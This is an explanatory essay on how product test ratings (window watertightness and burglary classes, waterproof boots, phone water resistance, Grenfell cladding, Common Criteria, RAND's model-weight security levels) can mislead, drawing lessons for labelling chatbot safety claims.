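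EN 1027, CEN's *Windows and doors* (2016), describes the test for watertightness. The laboratory mounts a complete window in a rig, tapes over any ventilation devices and sprays the outside from a row of nozzles, each delivering about two litres a minute. According to Underwood's *Understanding BS 6375-1*, a guide for British window sellers, the spray runs for 15 minutes with no extra air pressure. The tester then raises the pressure on the outside in five-minute steps to imitate wind driving rain against the window. The test ends when water repeatedly or continuously wets the inside face or any other part that should stay dry. Water that stays trapped within the frame does not count as a leak.

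The class depends on the highest pressure the window withstood. The German building-information site baukobox gives these values:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure (Pa) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 450 | 600 |

A class 1 window kept out the spray with no wind pressure. A class 4 window has to keep it out for half an hour, with the final five minutes at 150 Pa. Above 600 Pa, the label gives the pressure itself after an "E", as in E750 or E1050.

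Class 9 requires 600 Pa and the lowest class of raincoat requires 8,000 Pa, but these figures are not comparable, because the window test uses air to push sprayed water through the gaps in a whole window.

A letter after the number shows how the laboratory sprayed the window. "A" is for windows in exposed positions, and the nozzles point 24 degrees below the horizontal and soak the window from the top. "B" is for windows sheltered by a balcony or deep roof overhang, for example, and the nozzles point almost straight down. The manufacturer chooses the method based on where it expects the window to be installed. A 4B window has withstood the same air pressure as a 4A window but an easier spray, so a builder who ignores the letter could put it in a wall fully exposed to rain.

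Neither letter covers the joint between the frame and the wall, which can leak however well the window performed.

### Choosing a class for a house

Nothing in "4A" tells a householder whether 4A is enough. Oberacker (2002), in *Europa-Normen jetzt umsetzbar*, a German trade article on how to apply the new European standards, explains that they list properties without setting requirements for use. The planner has to work out what a particular building needs, and Oberacker shows how to do so for a two-storey building in a suburb of Karlsruhe:

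1. The windows are between 0 and 8 metres above the ground.
2. The national wind map puts Karlsruhe in zone 1.
3. A suburb belongs to terrain category III.
4. A table combines these three facts and gives a minimum watertightness class of 4A, which means 150 Pa in an exposed position.

The same table gives classes for wind load and air leakage, so the full answer is "B2 - 4A - 2". The three parts are easy to mix up. The article mislabels 4A, the watertightness class, as the class for air leakage when Oberacker spells out the code.

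The rating recommended for a window can change after the window is installed. Würth's *Bauphysikalische und befestigungstechnische Anforderungen an die Montage von Fenstern und Türen* (2017), a technical guide to fitting windows, compares a 2010 draft of the German rules with the 2014 standard. For an inland house under 10 metres tall in wind zone 1, the draft recommended wind-load class B1. The final standard recommended B2, because engineers' estimates of wind loads had gone up. A B1 rating would still have been accurate, but it would no longer have met the recommendation.

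Britain has its own rule, BS 6375-1, which starts from the local wind speed and adjusts it for factors such as altitude, distance from the coast and the slope of the ground. Underwood contrasts a dormer window on an isolated building high on a Scottish cliff with a bungalow in the centre of Oxford. The British Woodworking Federation (BWF)'s *Guide to Weather Performance Testing of Windows &amp; Doors* (2017) lists class 7A for windows but only class 3A for doors in the highest exposure category. A door and a window in the same wall face much the same weather, so the lower class is a concession to doors. BWF warns that a door which passed may still fail in extreme weather, and suggests testing doors to a higher level than the standard requires. It also cautions against choosing a much higher class than the site needs, because the extra cost can be out of proportion to the benefit.

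*Fenêtres et baies vitrées* (DEAL Martinique, 2018), a French government guide for Martinique, says to assume terrain category 0, the category for coasts open to the sea, when a site's exposure is unknown. A buyer who follows this advice may pay for more protection than the house needs, but is less likely to end up with too little.

A similar rule for chatbots would have to specify the threat condition each kind of product should withstand, whether it is a homework helper for schools or a system open to anonymous users worldwide. Without such a rule, a school could read a fully documented rating and still not know whether to buy the product.

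Makers of building products also have a standard way to say they are making no claim. In 2017 BWF told British window makers that they could declare "No Performance Determined" for weather performance, because the UK did not then require them to declare test results. A buyer who sees that entry doesn't learn how well the window keeps out rain, but knows not to assume that it passed a test.

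## When a real test result misleads

A genuine test result can mislead buyers in two ways. The test may differ from how people use the product, as when a laboratory dips a phone in clean, still water but its owner takes it into the sea. Or the laboratory may test something different from what the customer receives, such as an earlier version or a sample with extra parts.

### "Waterproof" boots

In October 2016 the British outdoor retailer Mountain Warehouse was selling a "Hurricane IsoGrip Waterproof Boot" on its website. A customer whose feet got wet complained to the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator.

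The retailer provided a report from a testing company. A machine had flexed the boot 15,000 times in a water bath to imitate walking, and no water had got in. The water came up to 20 mm above the feather line, where the upper meets the sole.

The ASA still ruled in 2017 that "waterproof" was misleading, because customers would expect their feet to stay dry on a wet walk. Mountain Warehouse said 15,000 flexes was normal in the industry but had no documents to prove it, and its correspondence with the testers contained much higher figures. The table converts the flex counts into rough walking distances, assuming each flex represents a stride (two steps) of 1.5 metres.

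| Flexes | Source of the figure | Purpose | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | ISO specification | Protective footwear | 7 km |
| 15,000 | Mountain Warehouse's test | This walking boot | 23 km |
| 100,000 | The company that ran the test | Calling any footwear waterproof | 150 km |
| 300,000 | The designers of the test | Wet-weather and military boots | 450 km |

On this estimate, the boot had survived one long day's walk in shallow water. The water also covered only about the bottom third of the boot, which was too low to support the claim. For wet-weather boots, the test's designers advise immersing the vamp, the upper front part.

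Mountain Warehouse pointed out that the boot's swing ticket and another page of its website mentioned the 20 mm limit. An online shopper might see neither before paying, and few shoppers know what a feather line is. The retailer also told the ASA that the boots were much less effective in deep puddles and long grass unless the wearer added gaiters. That information could have helped walkers and should have been next to the word "waterproof".

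"Keeps water out for 23 km" would be easier to understand than "15,000 flexes", but buyers could misread it in the same way as a one-hour fire rating, because a walker on a muddy path could easily get wet feet sooner. A good label for the boot would therefore give the water depth and the number of flexes, then list the ordinary conditions in which the seller already knows the boot leaks.

### A jacket "tested to -30C"

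The other complaint about Mountain Warehouse concerned a padded down jacket. The website described it as "Laboratory tested to - 30C" and warned that heat, physical activity, exposure time and perspiration would affect its performance and comfort. The customer said it did not keep out the cold even in mild weather.

The laboratory had measured the jacket's insulation on a heated manikin. From that measurement came three estimates of the lowest temperature a wearer could withstand:

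- -31°C while running or skiing
- -12°C while walking
- 0°C while standing still

The estimates differ so much because a jacket slows the loss of heat but does not produce any. In a simplified form, the lowest air temperature a wearer can stand is

T<sub>air</sub> = T<sub>skin</sub> − H × R

where T<sub>skin</sub> is the temperature of the skin, H is the heat the body gives off through each square metre of clothing, and R is the clothing's insulation. If the skin is at 33°C, H × R is 33 degrees for the person standing still and 64 degrees for the runner. R is the same for both, so the runner has to give off nearly twice as much heat. The jacket's contribution to the "-30C" claim is no greater than its contribution to the 0°C estimate.

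The ASA allowed the claim. It reasoned that customers would understand "laboratory tested" as a statement about test conditions, and would expect to stay warmer the more active they were. The laboratory had used an appropriate standard, and people differ in what they find comfortable.

This is a fair reading of the words, but the label did not serve the buyer well. Most people know that running keeps them warm, but few would guess that standing still changes the temperature rating by 31 degrees. The warning about physical activity did not make clear whether activity would help or harm the jacket's performance. Mountain Warehouse had all three estimates and published only the most flattering one, rounded by a degree. A label giving all three, such as "Down to -31°C running, -12°C walking, 0°C standing still", would have been shorter than the warning it printed.

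The ASA had to decide whether the advertisement was likely to mislead. Giving buyers the information they need is a higher standard. A label that met it would include the result for the most common use, and the whole range of results if they depend heavily on what the user does.

### A horse rug and a bucket of water

The ASA took a more lenient view of "waterproof" in another 2017 case, about a horse rug sold by R&R Country. The shop had draped the rug over a wheelbarrow, poured a bucket of water on it and waited ten minutes. The supplier also had an independent report that the fabric had passed the hydrostatic head test.

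The ASA published the fabric's result as "3000 m" of water pressure and gave the usual minimum for waterproof fabric as 1600 m. Both figures were presumably meant to be in millimetres, since a column of water 3,000 metres high exerts almost 300 times atmospheric pressure.

The test covered only the fabric, not the finished rug. The shop admitted that rain could still run down the horse's neck and into the lining. The ASA accepted the claim because it thought customers would expect some water to get in during heavy or continual rain. It had decided that people buying walking boots expected more protection than that.

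The two rulings are consistent because in both the ASA compared the test with what customers would expect. But under them "waterproof" means something different for each product, and a buyer who expects more than the ASA's typical customer can't tell from the word whether the product will meet that expectation. The horse's owner would not have had to guess if the label had read "waterproof fabric; rain can enter at the neck".

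### Phones in pools and the sea

Boots and horse rugs carried an unrated term. Phone makers gave some test conditions, and regulators still found their advertising misleading.

In November 2020 Italy's competition authority (AGCM) fined two Apple companies a total of €10 million. According to its announcement, *Apple fined 10 million for misleading and aggressive commercial practices* (2020), Apple had advertised eight iPhone models as water resistant for up to 30 minutes at maximum depths of one to four metres, depending on the model. The advertisements did not make clear that this held only under specific conditions, such as a controlled laboratory test in still, pure water.

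A rating that gives a depth and a time may be more misleading than "water resistant" alone, because a reader who sees two precise limits could reasonably assume that there are no others. A swimmer who keeps a phone within one metre of the surface for ten minutes stays within both limits, but those limits don't account for the chlorine in a pool or the movement of the water.

Apple's advertisements also carried a disclaimer that the guarantee did not cover damage from liquids. AGCM found that the disclaimer did not explain the limits of the claim, and that it could deceive customers because it did not specify whether it meant Apple's own guarantee or the one required by law. The fine also covered Apple's refusal to provide guarantee service for phones damaged by liquid, which AGCM treated as a separate, aggressive practice.

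Australia's Federal Court ordered Samsung's local company to pay A$14 million in 2022 for advertising that showed its phones in pools and the sea. Samsung admitted there was a material prospect that the charging port would corrode and stop working if a phone was submerged in pool or sea water and then charged while wet. The consumer regulator, the ACCC, reported that Samsung's parent company had been trying to reduce this corrosion before the phones went on sale.

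The phones gave a better warning than the advertisements, but only after the customer had bought one and got it wet. The comparison site Canstar Blue reported that all seven models displayed a message if the owner tried to charge them with water in the port.

The court case settled only some of the allegations made by the regulator, the ACCC. In its 2019 announcement of the case, *Samsung in court for misleading phone water resistance advertisements*, the ACCC complained of more than 300 advertisements for 15 models. It alleged that Samsung had claimed resistance "up to 1.5 metres deep for 30 minutes" and had not done enough testing to know how water affected the working life of a phone. The penalty concerned nine advertisements and seven models. Murphy (2022), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Samsung Electronics Australia Pty Ltd*, lists the misleading conduct as admitted,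 so the case is good evidence about the pool and sea advertisements but weaker evidence about the wider allegations.

A label can't list every test condition, but it should list those that ordinary users are likely to depart from, if doing so could change the result. A phone's water-resistance label should say that the test used pure water, because people take phones into pools and the sea, and chlorine and salt can damage the port. Most owners don't need to know the room temperature, which the laboratory also controls. Similarly, if a developer tested a chatbot's safeguards only in short conversations and the safeguards weaken in long ones, the label should state the length of the conversations tested.

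### Panels tested with rivets and sold as cassettes

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A public inquiry found that the flames spread so fast over the building mainly because it was clad in panels with a plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) traces how manufacturers tested and sold the materials.

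The panels were Reynobond 55 PE, made by Arconic. Each had 3 mm of polyethylene between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, hang them on hidden rails after a specialist had grooved and folded them into shallow trays called cassettes.

In December 2004 CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, tested both the riveted and cassette forms of the panels for Arconic. The European test exposes a sample to a gas burner and measures how the material reacts. The riveted panels got Class B, on a scale that runs from A1 (best) to F. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the sample was giving off heat at more than 400 kilowatts, and the cassettes got no class.

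Arconic kept telling customers that the product was Class B in either form. Its technical manager, Claude Wehrle, later said the company had considered the cassette result a fluke, since cassettes have fewer exposed edges and should burn less easily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry rejected this explanation. Cutting grooves for the folds exposes more of the core, and the tray-shaped cassettes can collect molten plastic. If Arconic had believed the result was a fluke, it would have had good reason to repeat the test.

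Arconic did not test cassettes again until 2011, when CSTB again had to stop the test early. Arconic then asked for a different test, which applied a small flame to a small flat sample, and got Class E. It did not tell British customers about this class, which a Spanish customer who learned of it described as "close to spontaneous combustion".

Even the riveted result was doubtful. The sample had a 50 mm air gap behind it, and riveted panels failed to reach Class B in later tests with a more realistic 20 mm gap. In 2016 Wehrle wrote in an internal email that Arconic had got its Class B by "arranging" the system to pass, though the Inquiry could not establish how.

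To stop a seller from doing this, a label would have to state the form in which the laboratory tested the product, and would apply only to that form. An architect using cassettes who read "Class B, riveted with a 50 mm air gap" would have known that the result was for a different form. The label should also mention every test of the same property on the same product, including those that failed or stopped early. Otherwise a manufacturer can test several forms and publish the best result, as Mountain Warehouse did with its temperatures.

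### Hidden boards, whole walls and changed products

Foam insulation makers also used the test results of one thing to sell another. Celotex made the RS5000 boards that builders put behind the panels at Grenfell. Kingspan made a competing board, K15. Only a small amount of K15 was used on the tower, but the Inquiry examined it because it influenced how other companies sold insulation for tall buildings.

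Both companies relied on BS 8414, a British test in which a laboratory builds a section of outside wall several metres tall, with cladding and insulation, and lights a large fire at the bottom. The result applies to that whole wall, so an insulation board that passes behind cement panels, which do not burn, could perform very differently behind panels with a plastic core.

According to the overview volume of the Inquiry's final report, Celotex passed the test in May 2014 after placing fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the wall. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, did not mention these boards in its report. Celotex then advertised RS5000 as acceptable for buildings more than 18 metres tall. An architect who copied the wall described in the BRE report would have left out the boards and built an untested wall.

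A test report should therefore list every component that could affect the result, and the laboratory should check the list against what it built. A seller's description is not enough, because the seller can benefit from leaving a component out.

Kingspan passed a BS 8414 test in 2005 and used it for years to sell K15 for tall buildings, whatever the rest of the wall was made of. Even an accurate description of the tested wall would not have supported that claim. A label has to show whether the result applies to the part or to the whole assembly, just as a chatbot's label has to distinguish the model from the system around it.

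Kingspan also changed how it made K15 in 2006, and walls containing the new version did disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. The company did not withdraw the 2005 test report until October 2020.

Arconic had done something similar with its panels. In 1997 a British laboratory tested Reynobond 160 PE, and the results qualified it for Class 0, a British grade for surfaces that do little to spread a fire. From about 2000 Arconic made Reynobond 55 PE, which used a different polyethylene and different coatings. A brochure from November 2005 still used the 1997 tests to claim Class 0 for Reynobond's polyethylene panels, although the laboratory had stated that its results applied only to the specimens it tested.

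Small changes do not always matter, and retesting a wall after every change of supplier would be expensive. But the manufacturer should not be the only judge of which changes matter. A labelling scheme can require the label to name the exact version tested, and require the seller either to repeat the test after a change or to publish the reason for thinking the old result still applies.

Manufacturers also tested surfaces separately from the material beneath them. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, asked Arconic for fire data for the back of its panels. Arconic sent a result for Reynolux, a solid aluminium sheet with a similar coating, and the BBA accepted it. As the Inquiry pointed out, part of the British test for Class 0 must be done on the complete product, because the material underneath can affect how the surface burns. Testing a coating on solid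 aluminium gives little information about the same coating on half a millimetre of aluminium with plastic behind it.

Evidence at the Inquiry's hearings in 2020 showed a similar problem with K15. Kingspan had claimed Class 0 based on tests of the foil facing, but the complete board did not meet that rating.

### What the certifiers missed

Most architects don't have time to read the test reports for every product in a building, so they rely on certificates, which are supposed to summarise the evidence independently. Arconic considered a BBA certificate essential for selling its panels in Britain.

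Class B applied only to the riveted form, according to CSTB's report on the riveted panels. The BBA's certificate of January 2008 was less accurate than the evidence behind it because it omitted this condition. It illustrated both forms and gave fire results without distinguishing between them.

Arconic was largely responsible. Its contract required it to give the BBA all its test data, but when the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel, Wehrle sent only the riveted result. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette test.

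The BBA could have noticed that something was missing. Hamo Gregorian, the project manager, considered the fixing method irrelevant because the BBA was certifying the flat panel as it left the factory. But the European fire test could not be done on a panel in that state, and nobody would put one on a building that way.

The certificate also contained the phrase "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The BBA had no British test results showing this for the polyethylene version. It had results for a fire-retardant version and a European Class B rating for the riveted polyethylene panel. British guidance allowed either Class B or Class 0 on tall buildings, although the two classes come from different tests and are not equivalent.

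In other certificates, the BBA used the same phrase for at least three kinds of evidence: a pass in the British tests, a pass by the same panel in another colour, or only a European Class B classification. Readers could not tell from the phrase whether the result was measured or inferred.

John Albon of the BBA argued that a careful reader of the whole certificate would have realised that the Class 0 tests had not covered the polyethylene panels, although he admitted the wording was "poor". The Inquiry agreed that competent professionals should have read the whole document, but still found the phrase misleading. A certificate saves readers little work if they have to figure out for themselves what was tested.

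The BBA's policy was that fire results applied only to the colours tested, and the certificate did state that other colours might perform differently. Arconic ignored this warning and used the certificate to sell every colour, including the "Smoke Silver" chosen for Grenfell.

The BBA reviewed the certificate in 2011 and confirmed that it was still valid. It sent Wehrle the review on 1 July, two days after CSTB wrote to Arconic about the second failed cassette test. Arconic did not pass the result on to the BBA. A label that included every condition from the test report and separated measurements from inferences would have prevented some of these errors, but it could not have disclosed a test that the BBA did not know about.

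### The UK's proposals on disclosing tests

The Inquiry recommended that certificates include copies of all the test results that support them, that manufacturers give the regulator each product's full testing history, and that the law require manufacturers to supply, on request, the results behind any claim about fire performance. The UK government accepted these recommendations in principle. The *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, published by the housing ministry (MHCLG) in February 2026, explains how the government would carry them out.

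The proposals give different information to different people:

- **Certifiers** would receive any past tests relevant to their assessment, including failed ones, and any later results that could affect the certificate.
- **The regulator** could demand any test information it needs to check that a product complies with the law. It could also require licensed testing and certification bodies to hand over cumulative data, such as the proportion of tests that products pass.
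- **Buyers** would find enough information on a certificate to support its claims, with test results "where appropriate". Manufacturers would have to take reasonable steps to meet legitimate requests for more.

That last proposal gives buyers less than the Inquiry wanted. Many companies had told the government that full disclosure could help competitors copy their designs, so MHCLG suggests that a manufacturer could ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement, or show them a paper copy in person. That might work for an architect choosing cladding for a tower, but it is a lot to ask of a small builder comparing six kinds of insulation.

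The duty to share failed tests with certifiers addresses the Arconic case most directly. Arconic already had that duty under its contract and broke it, so the proposal would mainly add the threat of punishment, which could include unlimited fines or imprisonment. Hidden failures would still be hard to detect. The regulator could look for them in the records of licensed British bodies, but CSTB is French, so that power might not have uncovered the cassette test.

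In an earlier paper, the government had considered making manufacturers declare before each test whether it was for research or for bringing a product to market. Results from the market tests would have gone to the people choosing or using the product. Declaring the purpose beforehand would stop a manufacturer from reclassifying a test as research after it went badly. The white paper replaces this idea with the duty to share relevant results, which leaves more room to argue about which results count. Wehrle had argued that the cassette test did not count because it involved a single sample and produced no valid classification.

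None of this is law yet. The consultation on the white paper ended in May 2026. The government is still analysing the responses, according to *National regulation*, a page from the construction products regulator, OPSS. For now, a voluntary code of practice, PAS 2000:2026, covers product information among other things.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released its AI model Llama 4 Maverick for developers to download. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from a different version of the model than the one Meta released.

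Meta's announcement noted that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it tended to give long, chatty answers with many emojis. Developers could not download it. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

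The case is far less serious than Grenfell. Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, and the leaderboard measures what people like, not whether a model is safe. But the mismatch was the same as with the panels, because real votes went to a different product from the one on offer.

Meta's disclosure was not enough because "experimental" did not reveal how the two versions differed or whether the difference affected the score. Most people would not even have noticed from the names that there were two versions, since the leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and the downloadable model was "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". Two versions of a chatbot can also look identical to a customer, whereas an architect can at least see whether a panel has rivets. A company that runs a model on its own computers can even replace it overnight without changing the name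 customers see.

Besides naming the exact version tested, as a complete claim does, the label should therefore state whether customers can get that version. If they cannot, the developer should either test the version they can get or leave the result off the label.

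## Ratings that name an attacker

Water in the hydrostatic test presses on the whole specimen at once and comes through wherever the cloth is weakest, so the tester does not need to know where the weak point is. A burglar can only work on one part of a window at a time, and chooses which part. A laboratory that tests a window against burglary therefore needs someone to choose where to attack, and the result depends on how well that person chooses.

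Suppose a burglar with certain tools could get in through the lock, the hinges or the strips that hold the glass, and would need t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> or t<sub>3</sub> minutes. The window resists that burglar for

T = min(t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, t<sub>3</sub>)

If testers who work as fast as the burglar try the lock and the hinges but forget the strips, they may record a time longer than T, and this mistake can only make the window look more secure than it is.

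The result also means little without a description of the attacker. "Withstood a five-minute attack" could refer to a teenager with a screwdriver or a locksmith with an angle grinder. A threat condition specifies the attacker, and the seller makes no claim about anyone stronger.

### The six burglars of EN 1627

The European standard EN 1627, CEN's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), defines burglar resistance as the ability to resist forced entry by physical force and "with the aid of predefined tools", so the tools are part of the definition. The standard has six main resistance classes, each based on a different hypothetical burglar. In the table, the descriptions of the burglars and most of the tools come from BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, a page from a Swiss testing laboratory, and the times come from Thermosash's *Resistance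 Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022).

| Class | Imagined burglar | Tools | Resistance time | Maximum total test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Opportunist with little time who avoids noise and knows nothing specific about the product | Kicks, shoulder, small simple tools | Usually none | – |
| RC2 | Opportunist with little information about the product | Adds screwdrivers, pliers, wedges, small handsaws | 3 min | 15 min |
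| RC3 | Opportunist with some information, who takes limited risks | Adds a crowbar, small hammer, hand-powered drill | 5 min | 20 min |
| RC4 | Experienced, expects a good haul, worries less about noise | Adds a heavy hammer, axe, chisels, battery drill | 10 min | 30 min |
| RC5 | Very experienced, determined and well prepared | Adds electric drill, jigsaw, angle grinder with a disc up to 125 mm | 15 min | 40 min |
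| RC6 | Very experienced, expects a large haul, does not worry about noise | Adds a splitting maul, heavier power tools, angle grinder with a disc up to 230 mm | 20 min | 50 min |

The resistance time counts only the minutes the tester spends working on the product, including tool changes of less than five seconds. The total test time adds rests, longer tool changes and pauses in which the team looks at the damage and decides what to try next. If a seller advertised an RC2 window as surviving "a 15-minute attack", the figure would come from the test, but the tester might have worked for only three of those minutes, and a burglar who already knew the weak point would not need to stop and plan.

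The tools change between classes as well as the times, so the minutes in different classes aren't directly comparable. An RC3 door has withstood a crowbar for five minutes. Nobody has measured how long it would withstand an angle grinder, and it could be much less.

### How testers look for weak points

The manual attack has its own standard, EN 1630 (CEN, 2021). Before the attack, the laboratory pushes on the product with steady loads and, in the three lowest classes, also strikes it. The manual test is meant to find weak points that those loads would not reveal.

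The team has at least two members, though only one may attack each area. They must be fit, alert and "well-motivated to maintain a sustained burglary attack". They must also know how manufacturers build burglar-resistant products and how burglars currently break in, and the standard recommends that laboratories exchange knowledge with the police. The team examines the product and notes which way each locking point disengages. They can then attack the locks, the moving parts, the hardware, the strips that hold the glass or "any other relevant areas". They do a pre-test so that they can learn from their mistakes before the main test. The product fails if they make an opening big enough for a test block of a set size to pass through.

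The burglar described by an RC2 rating has little idea how strong the window is, but the tester is an expert who has just inspected it. This is sensible, because a window maker can't rely on burglars staying ignorant. The standard limits the testers' tools and time rather than their knowledge. A laboratory could test a chatbot the same way, by telling testers how the safeguards work and limiting their hours and software.

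EN 1630 does not directly cover burglars who pick a lock, defeat an electronic lock by stealth, or pull the whole frame out of the wall. In classes RC2 to RC4, testers may not break through the glass to make their opening, because glass has a separate standard with its own classes.

Two variants, RC1 N and RC2 N, have no requirement for the glass. The laboratory still fits laminated security glass for the test, so an RC2 N window may pass with glass the customer does not get. BFH recommends installing such windows only where a burglar would struggle to reach them, at least three metres above and one metre to the side of anything a person could stand on, but buyers need to notice the letter N to know that this advice applies.

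The British committee responsible for windows and doors voted against the 2021 standards and appealed against their ratification. BSI (2021) explains in the foreword to its edition of EN 1627 that the standards omit attacks on locks that burglars are known to use in the UK. The committee also believed that laboratories could not reliably repeat each other's results. Experts therefore disagree about whether two laboratories apply the same load, even with a fixed list of screwdrivers. BSI directs readers to a British specification, PAS 24, which the building regulations in England, Wales and Scotland use.

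The manufacturer Arbonia avoids the unrated term "burglar-proof". Arbonia's *Burglar resistance* explains that any such product will eventually give way, and that how soon depends on the offender and the tool. It reports that RC2 or RC3 is generally considered sufficient for private homes. Three minutes of resistance may be enough on a street where a neighbour would hear the noise and call the police, but at an empty holiday cottage a burglar can keep going after that.

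### Scoring an attack in points

Computer security has no standard crowbar, so evaluators describe attackers in other ways. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which independent laboratories evaluate IT products, such as operating systems and bank cards, and national bodies certify them. Evaluators estimate how hard an attack is by giving it points for five factors. The general version runs between these extremes, according to O’Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, slides from an industry group that writes security standards for chips and devices:

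| What the attack needs | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1: under a week | 19: more than six months |
| Expertise | 0: a layman | 8: several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0: public information | 11: critical secrets |
| Access ("window of opportunity") | 0: unlimited | 10: difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0: standard | 9: several custom-made items |

A high total means few people could carry out the attack. An attack scores 1 point if a layman with ordinary equipment and public information can break the product in a few days, and the hardest attack on the scale scores 57.

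The total determines what grade of attacker could carry out the attack. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body at FMV, lists the grades as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Each level of testing covers attackers up to one of these grades. At level AVA_VAN.2, for instance, evaluators check that the product resists a Basic attacker. They report any remaining flaws that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but don't consider attacks that require a stronger attacker. A product can therefore pass with a known flaw if exploiting it takes a stronger attacker than the one named in the claim.

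Adding the points loses information. An attack that takes a layman seven months with easy access scores 19, and so does one that takes several experts less than a week but needs access that is difficult to get. A manufacturer that rebuilds its software every month might stop the layman but not the experts. A buyer needs the five separate scores to know which attackers the product was tested against.

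The version for smart cards scores each attack in two phases. Identification is the work of discovering the attack and making it succeed the first time, and exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card. Work that takes less than a day scores 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation. If the lowest-scoring successful attack totals 15 points or fewer across both phases, the card gets no rating, while a total of 31 or more means it resists a High attacker.

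O'Donoghue points out that evaluators have applied this method to products it was never meant for, because few alternatives exist. It focuses on physical attacks, while owners of connected devices worry more about remote ones. It is also poorly suited to attacks that have several parts. One attack on the protected area of an Android phone's processor required combining four vulnerabilities. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, which makes it look easy to find, but the attacker needed all four.

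The points can also go out of date, because a flaw that only experts could exploit last year may be exploitable by beginners this year, even though the product is the same. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attacker would need. When a product is built from components that evaluators have already examined, the official evaluation method (Common Criteria, 2022) normally lets them leave the components' old vulnerabilities alone, but they must re-examine any that new technology has made significantly easier to exploit.

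### Windows 2000 and the non-hostile user

In October 2002 Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had received Common Criteria certification for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved". Richard Clarke, an adviser to the US president, said in the announcement that such evaluations let customers make informed decisions. Windows 2000 had reached Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) on a scale from 1 to 7.

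An assurance level is a grade for how thoroughly evaluators checked that a product meets its requirements. The requirements are in a separate document called a protection profile. For Windows, this was the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), with some additions by Microsoft.

The profile is for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidents and casual attempts to get around security. The NSA wrote that it was not for situations that called for protection against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. The profile also assumes that:

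- administrators are not careless or hostile
- authorised users cooperate
- any other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules

An office that connected Windows 2000 to the internet broke the last of these assumptions straight away. Microsoft's announcement mentioned none of them.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained what the profile meant for ordinary buyers: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. Shapiro argued that "EAL4" alone was useless to a buyer because it expressed confidence that a product met some unknown set of requirements. A program that reliably paints the screen red could get EAL4 and still be useless to someone who needs a black screen.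 The accurate way to write the result was "CAPP/EAL4", after the profile's initials.

Even people who read the profile could misjudge it, because it describes the risk in its intended setting as "moderate". In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, Shapiro (2002) recommended reading this as "low", because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet. Shapiro called the habit of exaggerating the levels "grade inflation". Another list member objected that companies considered EAL4 systems good enough for serious use. Shapiro replied that the companies were wrong, since attackers routinely broke into such systems.

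Some of the criticism was overstated. Shapiro wrote that an EAL4 evaluation did not have to examine the software at all, but Microsoft said the laboratory had tested Windows at the source-code level. Shapiro also conceded that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete at the time, and that commercial rivals were no better. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people kept linking to Shapiro's essay as if it had discredited Common Criteria, when the usual problem was that people overstated what a certificate showed about security.

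The profile containing the threat condition was public. According to sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, a database record of the certificate, Microsoft's own 124-page security document also includes the assumption about cooperative users. But a customer who read only the announcement saw a level and a promise about real-world scenarios. The condition, like the 20 mm limit on Mountain Warehouse's boots, was where few buyers would look. It could have fitted in the headline as "EAL4, for cooperative users on a network under one management".

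### Five levels of protection for model weights

The nearest equivalent in AI rates how well a company protects a model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers with no monitoring and almost no restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as protection for a company that has become a priority target of a state. SL2 and SL4 cover attackers in between.

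RAND worked out the levels in four steps:

1. It sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, such as money, skill, staff and existing access to the company.
2. It listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting software that nobody has updated to bribery, extortion and an armed break-in.
3. With the help of experts, it scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), mostly assuming that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security.
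4. It assigned defences to levels. If a method scored above 1 for a category of attacker, the defence against it belonged in that attacker's level or a lower one.

The fourth step also involved judgement about how defences work together, so the levels do not follow mechanically from the scores.

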